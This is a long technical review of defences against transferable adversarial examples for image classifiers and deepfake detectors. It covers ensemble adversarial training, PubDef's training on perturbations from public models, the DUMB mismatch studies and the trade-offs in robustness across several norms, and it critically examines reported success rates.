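The ensemble-trained ImageNet networks became standard targets for new transfer attacks, so their performance against later attacks is unusually well documented. In 2021, the best attack that Huang and colleagues computed using only Inception v3 fooled one of these networks 77.4% of the time.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink*, went further. Their attack cuts the image into nine blocks at random positions, stretches some and shrinks others, and keeps the overall size the same. It makes 21 such versions, averages the source model's gradients over them, and takes ten steps with momentum. A 2026 revision of the paper adds a tilt to the image, as if a camera viewed it at an angle. Both versions use an ordinary Inception v3 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet images, one per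 class. The table gives attack success rates:

| Target | November 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| Inception v4, undefended | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Vision transformer, undefended | 60.5% | 61.0% |

The attack budget is nearly the same as the 16/256 used to train the defended networks, so a larger perturbation can't explain the collapse. Some of the errors may predate the attack, since these networks misclassify 20% to 24% of clean ImageNet images. But the worst transfer error Tramèr and colleagues found for the same three networks was between 27% and 34%. Against this source, two of the defended networks are nearly as easy to fool as an undefended Inception v4, and all three are much easier to fool than an undefended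 vision transformer, so a different architecture gave more protection than ensemble training did.

Conventional adversarial training appears to have held up better, but the evidence is shaky. The 2026 revision reports a success rate of 43.0% against an adversarially trained network, while the 2025 version reports 83.5% for the original form of the attack. The new tilt can't explain the difference, because the figure for SIA, an older attack, also fell, from 75.9% to 37.8%. In the 2025 version, 37.8% was SIA's score against another defence, which suggests that Liu and colleagues corrected mislabelled columns.

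All three ensemble-trained networks had an ordinary Inception v3 among their fixed sources, so the attack could use a familiar model as long as it computed the perturbations differently. The networks had trained on single-step perturbations, and the multi-step attacks of 2017 transferred too poorly to expose the weakness this left. The theoretical bound doesn't cover this case, where the future attack is much stronger than those used in training. A defender who adds source models but keeps the same single-step attack would still leave the network exposed to stronger attacks.

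## How many source models are enough?

Ensemble adversarial training used two or three ordinary networks as its fixed sources, but a defender could use any publicly available trained classifier. *PubDef*, a 2023 paper by Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues, describes a defence built this way. On CIFAR-10, training on perturbations from four public models gave 88.6% accuracy under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, and training on all 24 models in the pool added only about one percentage point. The choice of the four mattered much more, since training on four randomly chosen models gave an average of 62.9%.

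### An attacker with only public models

The attacker in this threat model can download any public model for the same task and run any known attack on it. They don't know the target's weights or training data, they can't train or fine-tune a network, and they can't send the target a long series of queries. The defender also knows about these public models.

This attacker is weaker than the one Tramèr and colleagues defined, who can train a copy of the target. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that companies have other ways to stop the stronger attacks, such as keeping the weights secret, returning only the predicted class and limiting queries. None of these stops someone who uses a downloaded model as the source of the attack. They also think that training a good source model may cost many attackers more than the attack is worth.

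Under this restriction, an attacker with 24 source models and 11 attack algorithms has 264 options for each image. The defender's model only has to classify the image correctly at those 264 points in the cube of allowed perturbations, while a defense against white-box attacks has to cover the whole cube.

### Guessing the attack or training on all of them

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game. In the simple version, the defender trains a separate model against each attack and chooses which one will classify the image, while the attacker chooses which attack to use. Neither sees the other's choice. In an invented example with two sources, the accuracies are:

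| | Attack from source 1 | Attack from source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on source 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Model trained on source 2 | 60% | 90% |

A defender who always uses the first model gets 50% accuracy, because the attacker will use source 2. One who always uses the second gets 60%, because the attacker will use source 1. If the defender instead picks the first model 40% of the time, accuracy is $0.4\times95+0.6\times60=74\%$ against source 1 and $0.4\times50+0.6\times90=74\%$ against source 2, so both sources work equally well for the attacker. If the attacker also mixes the two sources in the right proportion, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Such an equilibrium always exists in a game of this kind, and linear programming can find it.

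With four real public models as sources and PGD as the only algorithm, accuracy at the equilibrium was 73.0%.

In the second version, the defender trains one model on a mixture of attacks:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta_i,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation from attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker uses it. As in ensemble adversarial training, the perturbations don't depend on the weights $\theta$. This game has no known efficient solution, so Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that all four attacks were equally likely and trained a single model on that mixture. Its accuracy against the four sources was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%, and the worst of these was 17 points better than the equilibrium with separate models. The separate models do worse because each is good against its own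 source but weak against some of the others, so the defender has to guess which attack is coming.

The exact mixture of attacks made little difference on CIFAR-10. Six training schemes reached transfer accuracies between 86.1% and 88.9%. The schemes included using one random attack per batch, using all attacks at once, using only the hardest one or two, and giving more weight to attacks with a high recent loss. The random scheme, the simplest, reached 88.6%.

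On ImageNet the range was wider, from 57.3% to 63.0%, which is why the paper gives two headline results for that dataset. Training on all attacks at once gave 62.3%, and weighting them by recent loss gave 63.0%. The 0.7-point difference means little, since each scheme has only one reported score.

### One source for each type of training

Sitawarin and colleagues choose the sources by sorting public models into four types by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget, and training to withstand image corruptions such as noise and blur. The defender takes the most robust public model of each robust type and any ordinary model. After training, the defender tests the network against attacks from every public model. If attacks from another model of the same type succeed more often than those from the chosen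 source, the defender swaps that model in. CIFAR-10 needed no swaps, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each. The defender used only three sources for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because public $\ell_2$-trained models were hard to find for those datasets.

Training type had the largest effect in their experiments, which makes it a better basis for sorting models than architecture, and later results support this. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with PGD at a budget of 4/255. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it 0.4% of the time, while those from three adversarially trained networks of other designs, two of them transformers, fooled it 6.8% to 7.4% of the time. Sharing a training type therefore mattered more than sharing an architecture, although all these rates are well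 below the 32.2% for the network's own perturbations.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern across 181 models and nine attacks. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from undefended sources lowered the accuracy of defended models by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 7 to 9 points for perturbations from defended sources. Against undefended models, undefended sources did far more damage than defended ones. The researchers divided models only into defended and undefended, so their results can't confirm the finer division into $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and corruption training.

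Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten defended models of increasing robustness as a source and found that robustness didn't predict how well the perturbations transferred to other defended models. This casts some doubt on choosing the most robust model of each type. A robust source might still be better to train on, but stronger attacks wouldn't be the reason.

### The test against 264 attacks

The defended networks were a WideResNet-34-10 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They were trained only on PGD perturbations, using four perturbed versions of each image per source model, each made from a different random start. More starts gave little extra protection. On CIFAR-10, transfer accuracy was 0.5 points lower with one version than with four, and 1.2 points higher with eight.

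The defender computes these perturbations once. With four sources, four versions and ten PGD steps, this takes as long as 16 epochs of white-box adversarial training. Each training epoch afterwards takes a fifth as long as a white-box one, so a 50-epoch run takes as long as $16+0.2\times50=26$ white-box epochs instead of 50. Later runs can reuse the perturbations.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared their defence with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture and with two defences designed for transfer attacks, DVERGE and TRS. Both combine several networks and try to make them fail on different inputs. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made from the other members. TRS penalises members whose gradients are large or point the same way. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by the lowest accuracy under any of the 264 attacks:

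| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% / 59.6% | 6.3% / 2.1% | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

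On CIFAR-10, PubDef is more accurate under its worst attack than the adversarially trained network is on clean images. On CIFAR-100, PubDef leads the best rival, TRS, by 11.7 points. DVERGE was designed for CIFAR-10 and barely trained on CIFAR-100, so its score there is weak evidence about the method. The test is also harder than most because half of the 24 source models had robust training, whereas most papers on transfer attacks use only undefended sources. Fenaux and colleagues found that this practice understates the damage to defended CIFAR-10 models by a factor of nearly four.

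Two of the baseline scores look too low, though. The ImageNet baseline is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, and the ImageNet attack sources include one matching that description. The CIFAR-100 baseline also seems to be among the sources used to attack it. If the evaluation didn't exclude attacks generated from the baselines themselves, these baselines faced white-box attacks while PubDef faced only transfer attacks.

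The size of the drops suggests that this happened. The ImageNet baseline lost 27 points, but defended ImageNet models lost only about 8 points on average to the best transfer attack that Fenaux and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, where the baseline isn't among the sources, it lost 16.5 points, close to the 17 they found. The studies used different sources and attacks, so this isn't proof. If it did happen, PubDef's true lead on ImageNet is much smaller than 26 points, but its advantage in clean accuracy and the whole CIFAR-10 result would remain.

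DVERGE and TRS also test a different idea, that a defender should make gradients differ instead of training on the attacks. Without adversarial training, they kept only 33.4% and 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly because they make the ensemble members differ from one another and not from the attacker's models. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built a version of TRS that pushes the defended network's gradients away from those of fixed public models. It reached 49.9%, 20 points better than plain TRS but 39 points worse than training on the public models' perturbations.

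### More sources or better ones?

When they trained with two or three models of each type, or with all 24, transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about one point and clean accuracy fell by about one. Changing which models they used had much larger effects:

| Sources used in training, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Lowest transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One of each type, chosen by the rule | 96.1% | 88.6% |
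| The same without the ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| The same without the $\ell_\infty$ model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| The same without the $\ell_2$ model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| The same without the corruption model | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| One random model of each type (average) | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Four random models from the pool (average) | 95.2% | 62.9% |

Robustness falls by 28.5 points without the $\ell_2$ source and by 31.7 points without the corruption source, and in both cases the most damaging attack came from the missing type. The pattern held when a second model of another type replaced the missing source, which removed the possible effect of having three sources instead of four. However, the loss from omitting corruption training became noticeably smaller.

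Single-source training shows why $\ell_\infty$ and ordinary sources matter less. A network trained only on the $\ell_2$ source kept over 80% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ sources, and one trained only on the corruption source kept over 80% against ordinary sources. Training on an $\ell_\infty$ source, however, gave little protection against $\ell_2$ sources. The $\ell_2$ and corruption sources therefore provide much of the protection that the other two types would. The $\ell_2$ source alone gave more than 55% accuracy under the worst attack, and adding an $\ell_\infty$ and an ordinary source raised this only to 56.9%, because neither covered the corruption models.

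The random draws separate the effect of the sources' variety from the effect of their quality. Half the pool is ordinary models, so four random picks include all four types only 7% of the time, and networks trained on random picks did worse than white-box adversarial training. Guaranteeing one model of each type added 14 points. Choosing the models by the rule added another 11, which variety of type can't explain because both sets covered all four types. A defender who took any four models of the right types should expect a result closer to 77% than 89%. On CIFAR-100, covering every type made almost no difference (44.2% compared with 44.0%), while choosing by the rule still added nearly 7 points.

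### Why four sources might cover 24

PubDef lost little accuracy when attackers used source models or algorithms not used in its training. Accuracy dropped from the worst training attack to the worst attack overall by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 (90.3% to 88.6%), 1.8 on CIFAR-100 (52.6% to 50.8%) and 7.6 on ImageNet (70.6% to 63.0%).

However, the new attacks were only partly new, because all 11 algorithms follow a source model's gradient and several are close variants of PGD, such as PGD with momentum. The swapping step also checks the defence against every public model, so on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the supposedly unseen source models influenced which ones were chosen for training. The threat model permits this, but it makes the result weaker evidence of robustness to attacks from models published later.

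Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy only a few dimensions. To check, they measured the cosine similarity between perturbations of the same CIFAR-10 image from different attacks:

| Perturbations compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Both from $\ell_2$-trained sources | 0.24 |
| Both from $\ell_\infty$-trained sources | 0.23 |
| One from each of these two types | 0.17 |
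| Both from ordinary sources | 0.04 |

Unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions would have an average cosine of about zero, so adversarially trained models clearly share directions. The figure of 0.17 is the best evidence for this because it comes only from pairs of different models. The averages within a type may also include pairs of attacks on the same source model, which are likely to be similar. A type with four models and 11 algorithms has 44 perturbations per image, and 23% of their pairs share a source. With 12 ordinary models, the share is 8%. If same-source pairs had a cosine of 0.5 and all other pairs had zero, the averages would be 0.12 and 0.04. The ordinary models might therefore share almost no directions with one another.

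A second analysis looked for the directions along which the perturbations of an image vary most. For adversarially trained sources, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Since 44 perturbations can span at most 44 dimensions, the 15 should be compared with 44 rather than with the image's full 3,072 dimensions. The analysis covered only three images.

Shared directions are thus a reasonable explanation for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ sources but a poor one for the ordinary sources. Yet PubDef kept 83.4% accuracy without training on any ordinary source. Perhaps perturbations from ordinary sources are easy to resist, as they were for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

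### More sources for the attacker

Attackers can combine public models too. Sitawarin and colleagues built three groups of four source models, with one model of each type in every group, and ran all 11 attack algorithms on each group. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy against the best of these 33 attacks, which was weaker than the best single-source attack.

Four models may be too few for an attacker, though. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight ImageNet targets with perturbations of up to 16 out of 255. A momentum attack using four fixed source models succeeded 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 93.2% using 20 models. The extra models helped most against vision transformers, raising the success rate against one of them from 54.7% to 85.5%. With PGN, a stronger attack, the gain was smaller, from 92.9% with four models to 97.6% with 20.

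The attacker doesn't need to use all 20 models at every step. When Yang and colleagues drew a new random four from the 20 for each of the ten steps, the momentum attack reached 88.4% with the same amount of computation as the four-model version. They also tested small groups of models against four defences. Using the same three models throughout gave an average success rate of 30.8%. Rotating three models from a pool of four raised this to 35.1%, almost the same as the 35.2% from using all four at every step. The gain therefore came from including another model in the attack, not from computing more gradients per step.

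PubDef wasn't one of the targets tested, and its training on robust sources may protect it. But the finding that four sources are enough holds for a defender who faces mostly single-source attacks. An attack that rotates through all 24 public models would stay within the threat model and be a harder test.

### Outside the threat model

PubDef doesn't protect against an attacker who obtains its weights. PGD with the network's own gradient reduces its accuracy to 0%, so a company can't rely on it in software from which customers can extract the weights.

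Attacks that query the target also work well against PubDef. Under the Square attack on CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 55.2% accuracy after 100 queries and 8.8% after 1,000, while the adversarially trained network kept 77.9% and 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, PubDef kept 0.3% after 1,000 queries, less than the 1.8% kept by a network with no defence. Against these attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues rely on a separate defence that adds random noise to each query. With it, PubDef kept 79.8% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, and the adversarially trained network kept 78.9%. An otherwise undefended network with the same noise kept 66.2%, so much of the protection comes from the noise.

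The assumption that attackers can't train anything is harder to defend. The LGV attack trains a public model a little further at a high learning rate before computing perturbations. When Fenaux and colleagues ran it on their most robust CIFAR-10 source, it lowered the accuracy of undefended models by 89.5 points, compared with 26.8 for the next best attack from that source. They suggest that the extra training undoes the source's adversarial training. If so, an attacker could turn one type of public source into another, and a defence that relies on covering each type would face attacks from models that nobody has published.

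Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a better-funded attacker might bypass PubDef by training a private source model from scratch, but they didn't measure how well this would work. Data-centric robust learning, which also trains on a precomputed collection of perturbations, proved vulnerable to a source model trained on that same collection.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of PubDef or an attack aimed at it. Such an attack would be easy to set up because PubDef's source models and training recipe are public. Anyone with the training data could train a second PubDef network and compute the perturbations on that. *MAPE* (2026) also uses perturbations from several sources, but its defence is a separate model that removes perturbations and can protect classifiers it wasn't trained with.

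## Does broader training hold against new attacks, new data and other kinds of perturbation?

PubDef lost at most 7.6 percentage points when attackers used sources or algorithms outside its training, but those attacks still used kinds of images and a perturbation budget familiar from training. Results are less encouraging when tests change more than the source or algorithm. In an experiment on deepfake detectors, the most varied training cut the success of transfer attacks from 68.7% to 6.2% on familiar data, but gave no protection on images from another collection.

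### Eight cases of mismatch

An attacker who trains a source model has to guess the defender's dataset source, model architecture and balance of examples across classes. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) introduces DUMB, a testing framework that covers all eight combinations of match and mismatch between attacker and defender on these three factors. In about 13,000 tests on undefended image classifiers, a mismatch in any of the three noticeably weakened the attacks.

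Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied four of the eight cases to deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as genuine or altered. They kept the classes balanced and varied only the data and the architecture.

The experiments used five detectors that rely on different traces of forgery. Xception is a general image network, and UCF uses features that different forgery methods have in common. RECCE learns to reconstruct faces while it classifies them. SPSL and SRM use an image's frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness varies across it. The attacks were FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, which was designed for deepfake detectors and perturbs both pixels and frequencies. All three had a perturbation budget of 9/255.

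Serrano and colleagues trained every detector on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine and forged videos. In each of the 11 adversarial training strategies, 80% of the training images were clean and 20% were perturbed. Seven strategies generated perturbations on an undefended network with the detector's architecture, using one, two or all three of the study's attacks. The other four used source models of several architectures, with either one attack or all three. Strategies that combined attacks or source models split the 20% equally among them, so adding variety didn't increase the number of perturbed images.

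### What variety added on familiar data

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the detectors and the three attacks. "New data" means the test images came from Celeb-DF-V2, a collection of face swaps made with a different method.

| Training perturbations | Same data, same architecture | Same data, other architecture | New data, same architecture | New data, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
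| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, own architecture | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several architectures | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, own architecture | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
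| All three, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, training with more source architectures and with more attacks both helped against perturbations from other architectures. With PGD as the only training attack, using several source architectures instead of one cut attack success from 34.2% to 14.4%. Adding the other two attacks cut it to 6.2%. When the perturbations came from the detector's own architecture, training with several sources made little difference, and with FPBA or all three attacks it made the result slightly worse.

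However, the same five undefended detectors supplied the perturbations for training and testing, although the test images were new. The 6.2% therefore measures robustness to three known attacks from known source models, not to attacks from a detector the defender has never seen. PGD with several sources faced a harder test than the most diverse strategy, because its training included only one of the three test attacks. If PGD never succeeded in the test, the other two attacks must have averaged a success rate of about 22% to bring the overall average to 14.4%.

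The rows for a detector's own architecture give better evidence about new sources, because the other architectures played no part in that training. Training on PGD lowered the success rate of those other architectures' perturbations from 68.7% to 34.2%, and training on all three attacks lowered it to 20.1%. So part of the protection carries over to new source models, at least those without adversarial training, which were the only kind tested. Earlier experiments found that adversarially trained sources are much more dangerous to an adversarially trained target.

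Serrano and colleagues computed the perturbations on the undefended detector and didn't recompute them after adversarial training. The case with the same data and architecture, which they call white-box, is therefore not white-box for the trained detector. The 1.1% success rate doesn't measure how well an attack would work if the attacker had the defended detector's weights.

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, reports that an adversarially trained ensemble of network intrusion detectors, which look for malicious traffic, reduced average attack success from 41% to 3%. A single surrogate network generated the attacks, so the result doesn't show how the ensemble would handle attacks from a different surrogate.

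### New images

On the new images, when the architecture also differed, the most diverse strategy, a mixture of all three attacks, scored 57.0% (lower is better). This was slightly worse than both PGD with several sources (54.1%) and no adversarial training (55.8%). The best result, 48.9%, came from training with several sources and FPBA, a single attack designed for the task.

When both the data and the architecture were new, training with several source architectures lowered attack success by about 3 to 10 points compared with training with one, whichever attacks the detector had trained on. But in most cases this only offset harm done by adversarial training itself. For example, FGSM training with one source raised attack success by 10 points over the undefended detectors, and adding sources brought it back to the undefended level. Serrano and colleagues report one average per strategy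 and no spread across training runs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

They nevertheless describe the most diverse strategy as giving modest reductions on new data. Their other measure, the attack mitigation rate, is more favourable:

$$\text{mitigation rate}=\frac{\text{success before training}-\text{success after training}}{\text{success before training}}$$

For the most diverse strategy, this mitigation rate was +2.0% with new data and another architecture, although average attack success had risen. That can happen when researchers average the ratios. Suppose training lowers an attack's success from 20% to 5% on one detector and raises it from 60% to 85% on another. Average success rises from 40% to 45%, but the mitigation rates of 75% and −42% average about +17%. The plain success rate is a better measure of how many attacked images get past the detectors.

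The attack does not cause all the errors on new data. Serrano and colleagues count every misclassified attacked image as a success, including those the detector would have misclassified anyway. They measure clean performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image. For undefended detectors, AUC was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ and 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2. If the scores for fake and genuine images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 79.8% means that even the best cut-off misclassifies about 28% of clean images. Roughly half of the 55.8% attack success rate could therefore come from errors the detector would make without an attack.

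Poorer performance on clean images doesn't seem to explain why training failed to help. The most diverse strategy had the highest AUC on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images, 82.9%, while its AUC on FaceForensics++ fell only to 94.3%. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfit to the traces that perturbations left on the training images. This is plausible because the perturbations came from fixed networks and a single collection, so a detector could learn to recognise them instead of becoming robust. The network trained with data-centric robust learning classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which may be a sign of the same shortcut. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

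In the deepfake experiment, every source and target model trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images changed. "New data" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the original DUMB framework, where the attacker and the defender train on different datasets. The result applies to a detector tested on unfamiliar images, and it doesn't show what happens when the attacker lacks the defender's training data.

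### Attacks left out of training

Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. Each detector trained only on perturbations from its own architecture, so the columns below combine a new attack with a new source architecture. Each cell gives attack success without adversarial training, then with it.

| Training attacks | Test attack | Same data, other architecture | New data, other architecture |
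|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and FGSM | FPBA | 59.9% → 39.9% | 51.5% → 66.2% |
| PGD and FPBA | FGSM | 56.5% → 38.9% | 49.2% → 56.5% |
| FGSM and FPBA | PGD | 89.8% → 39.5% | 66.7% → 72.9% |

This is the experiment's fairest test of whether training generalises. Training cut the success of each unseen attack by 18 to 50 points on familiar images, but raised it by 6 to 15 points on new ones.

Serrano and colleagues conclude from these figures that training should cover as many attacks as possible. But the fact that leaving out an attack makes it more successful only shows that training on an attack helps against that attack. To find out whether variety helps against unseen attacks, one has to compare training on two attacks with training on one. Their detailed results allow this for perturbations from the detector's own architecture. The averages over the five detectors are:

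| Unseen test attack | After training on one attack | After training on both others |
|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 29.5% (PGD) or 43.4% (FGSM) | 35.7% |
| FGSM | 31.1% (PGD) or 32.1% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| PGD | 50.6% (FGSM) or 52.3% (FPBA) | 29.7% |

Adding the second attack to training helped a great deal against PGD but hardly at all against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone worked better than training on PGD and FGSM together, possibly because adding FGSM, the weaker attack, halved the number of PGD examples. A more varied training set can therefore give less protection if the added perturbations replace stronger ones.

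### How often adversarial training backfires

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) studied the same question on a larger scale, using three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 images from Bing and another 10,000 from Google. On each set, they trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) at four levels of class balance, which gave 24 undefended source models per task. They also trained a version of each model with each of nine kinds of adversarial training, for a total of 240 target models per task, including the undefended ones. They tested the targets with seven attack algorithms and six simple image changes, such as blurring, in almost 130,000 evaluations across all tasks.

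Most strategies worked well against strong attacks and hardly changed clean performance. The best strategy, adaptive training, computes new perturbations during training and gradually enlarges them. Its largest gain was on the bicycle task, where it removed 96.7% of an attack's success. But in 20.5% of all evaluations, adversarial training left the target more vulnerable than ordinary training did.

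That figure overstates the problem. Nearly three-quarters of the failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before training. If such an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, even though the attack fools only one more image in a hundred. Attacks that had succeeded more than 60% of the time accounted for under 3% of the failures, and the average loss in those cases was small.

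Marchiori and colleagues report that failures concentrated in the two cases where the architecture and the class balance both differed. But those two cases also contain half the tests, because most pairs of models differ in both respects. Dividing each case's share of the failures by its share of the tests gives approximate failure rates, assuming that the tests were spread evenly over the combinations:

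| Source and target | Share of tests | Share of failures | Approximate failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same architecture | 16.7% | 9.1% | 11% |
| Same data, other architecture | 33.3% | 42.8% | 26% |
| Other data, same architecture | 16.7% | 9.6% | 12% |
| Other data, other architecture | 33.3% | 38.5% | 24% |

Failures were about twice as common when the architectures differed, while a difference in training data had almost no effect. The deepfake result appears to be the opposite because the experiments changed different things. Photos of cats from Bing and Google are much alike, but the two deepfake collections contain different kinds of forgery, and undefended detectors already performed poorly on the unfamiliar one.

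By the same calculation, FGSM training failed in about 27% of tests and PGD training in about 17%. Training on a mix of FGSM and PGD examples failed in about 18%, no better than PGD alone, and lowered clean performance by about 4%. Taking the examples from other architectures reduced the failure rate to about 15%. Keeping FGSM but gradually increasing the size of its perturbations reduced it to about 14%, so varying the size helped at least as much as varying the source of the examples.

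These results come from older networks on easy tasks, with very large training perturbations. The FGSM and PGD examples had a budget of 0.2 (51/255), more than six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. All the source models were again undefended. The failure rates are useful for comparing the strategies, but they are a poor guide to how often adversarial training would backfire on a current model at a normal budget.

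### Perturbations outside the cube

All of these defences train mainly on small changes to every pixel. An attacker could instead make large changes to a few pixels, within a budget on the perturbation's $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm. Two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show how much the choice of norm matters:

| Perturbation | Largest change ($\ell_\infty$) | Length ($\ell_2$) | Total change ($\ell_1$) |
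|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 numbers change by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 96 |
| 24 numbers change by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 12 |

The sparse perturbation has one-eighth of the total change, but its largest change is 16 times the usual limit. Training only inside the $\ell_\infty$ cube never includes this perturbation, however thoroughly it covers the cube. Similarly, a model trained only on sparse changes may be vulnerable to a faint pattern across the whole image.

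Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in some cases no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. In their example, the label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features are mostly noise, but each is slightly correlated with the label, so their sum is informative.

Suppose the data has one strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 for one label and −0.02 for the other. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may move every feature by 0.04 can reverse the averages of all the weak features but barely change the strong one. An $\ell_1$ attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but reversing all the weak averages would take a total change of 400.

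A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore safe from the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, and one that relies on the sum of the weak features is safe from the $\ell_1$ attacker. Using both kinds of feature doesn't make a classifier safe from both attackers. If the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1, the input could be a +1 that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker altered or a −1 that the $\ell_1$ attacker altered. The classifier can't tell which, so it can only guess. Tramèr and Boneh prove that its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%.

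Real images may not behave like this example, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that they do. Their proof shows that the two kinds of robustness can conflict, but experiments are needed to measure how much they conflict on real data.

### The cost of training on several norms

Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of training on $n$ types of perturbation at once. For each image, they compute one perturbation $\delta_i$ of each type and train either on the most harmful one or on all of them equally:

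$$L_{\max}=\max_i L(\theta,\,x+\delta_i,\,y),\qquad L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,\,x+\delta_i,\,y)$$

Both need a separate attack for each type, so the cost of the attacks grows in proportion to $n$. On CIFAR-10 they allowed an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ budget of about 7.8. The table gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under both types of attack:

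| Training perturbations | Union accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.1% |
| Both, averaged | 59.4% |
| Both, most harmful | 61.1% |

The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had 71.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so nearly all of its weakness was to $\ell_1$ attacks. Training only on $\ell_1$ transferred much better to the other attack type, with 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The best $\ell_1$ specialist reached 66.2%, the most a single network could be expected to score on both types. Training on both scored five points lower than that, but far higher than training on either alone.

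Training on strong attacks from three norms failed much more badly on MNIST, where it produced gradient masking. The network learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't raise them above the threshold, so this is a sound defence against that attack. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The network therefore seemed robust to all three norms until Tramèr and Boneh reduced its accuracy to 52% with attacks that don't need gradients.

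Training on each type of perturbation separately doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that combine them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on $\ell_\infty$ noise and on small rotations and shifts, and it kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either. When the attacker could use part of each budget on the same image, such as half the noise and half the rotation, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise in this way lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

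*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes stochastic adversarial training to avoid the growing computation. The method samples one type of perturbation at a time instead of computing them all, on the conjecture that training must cover the whole threat model but not all at once. PubDef's simplest scheme is similar, picking one source at random for each batch.

### Multi-norm training in 2025 and 2026

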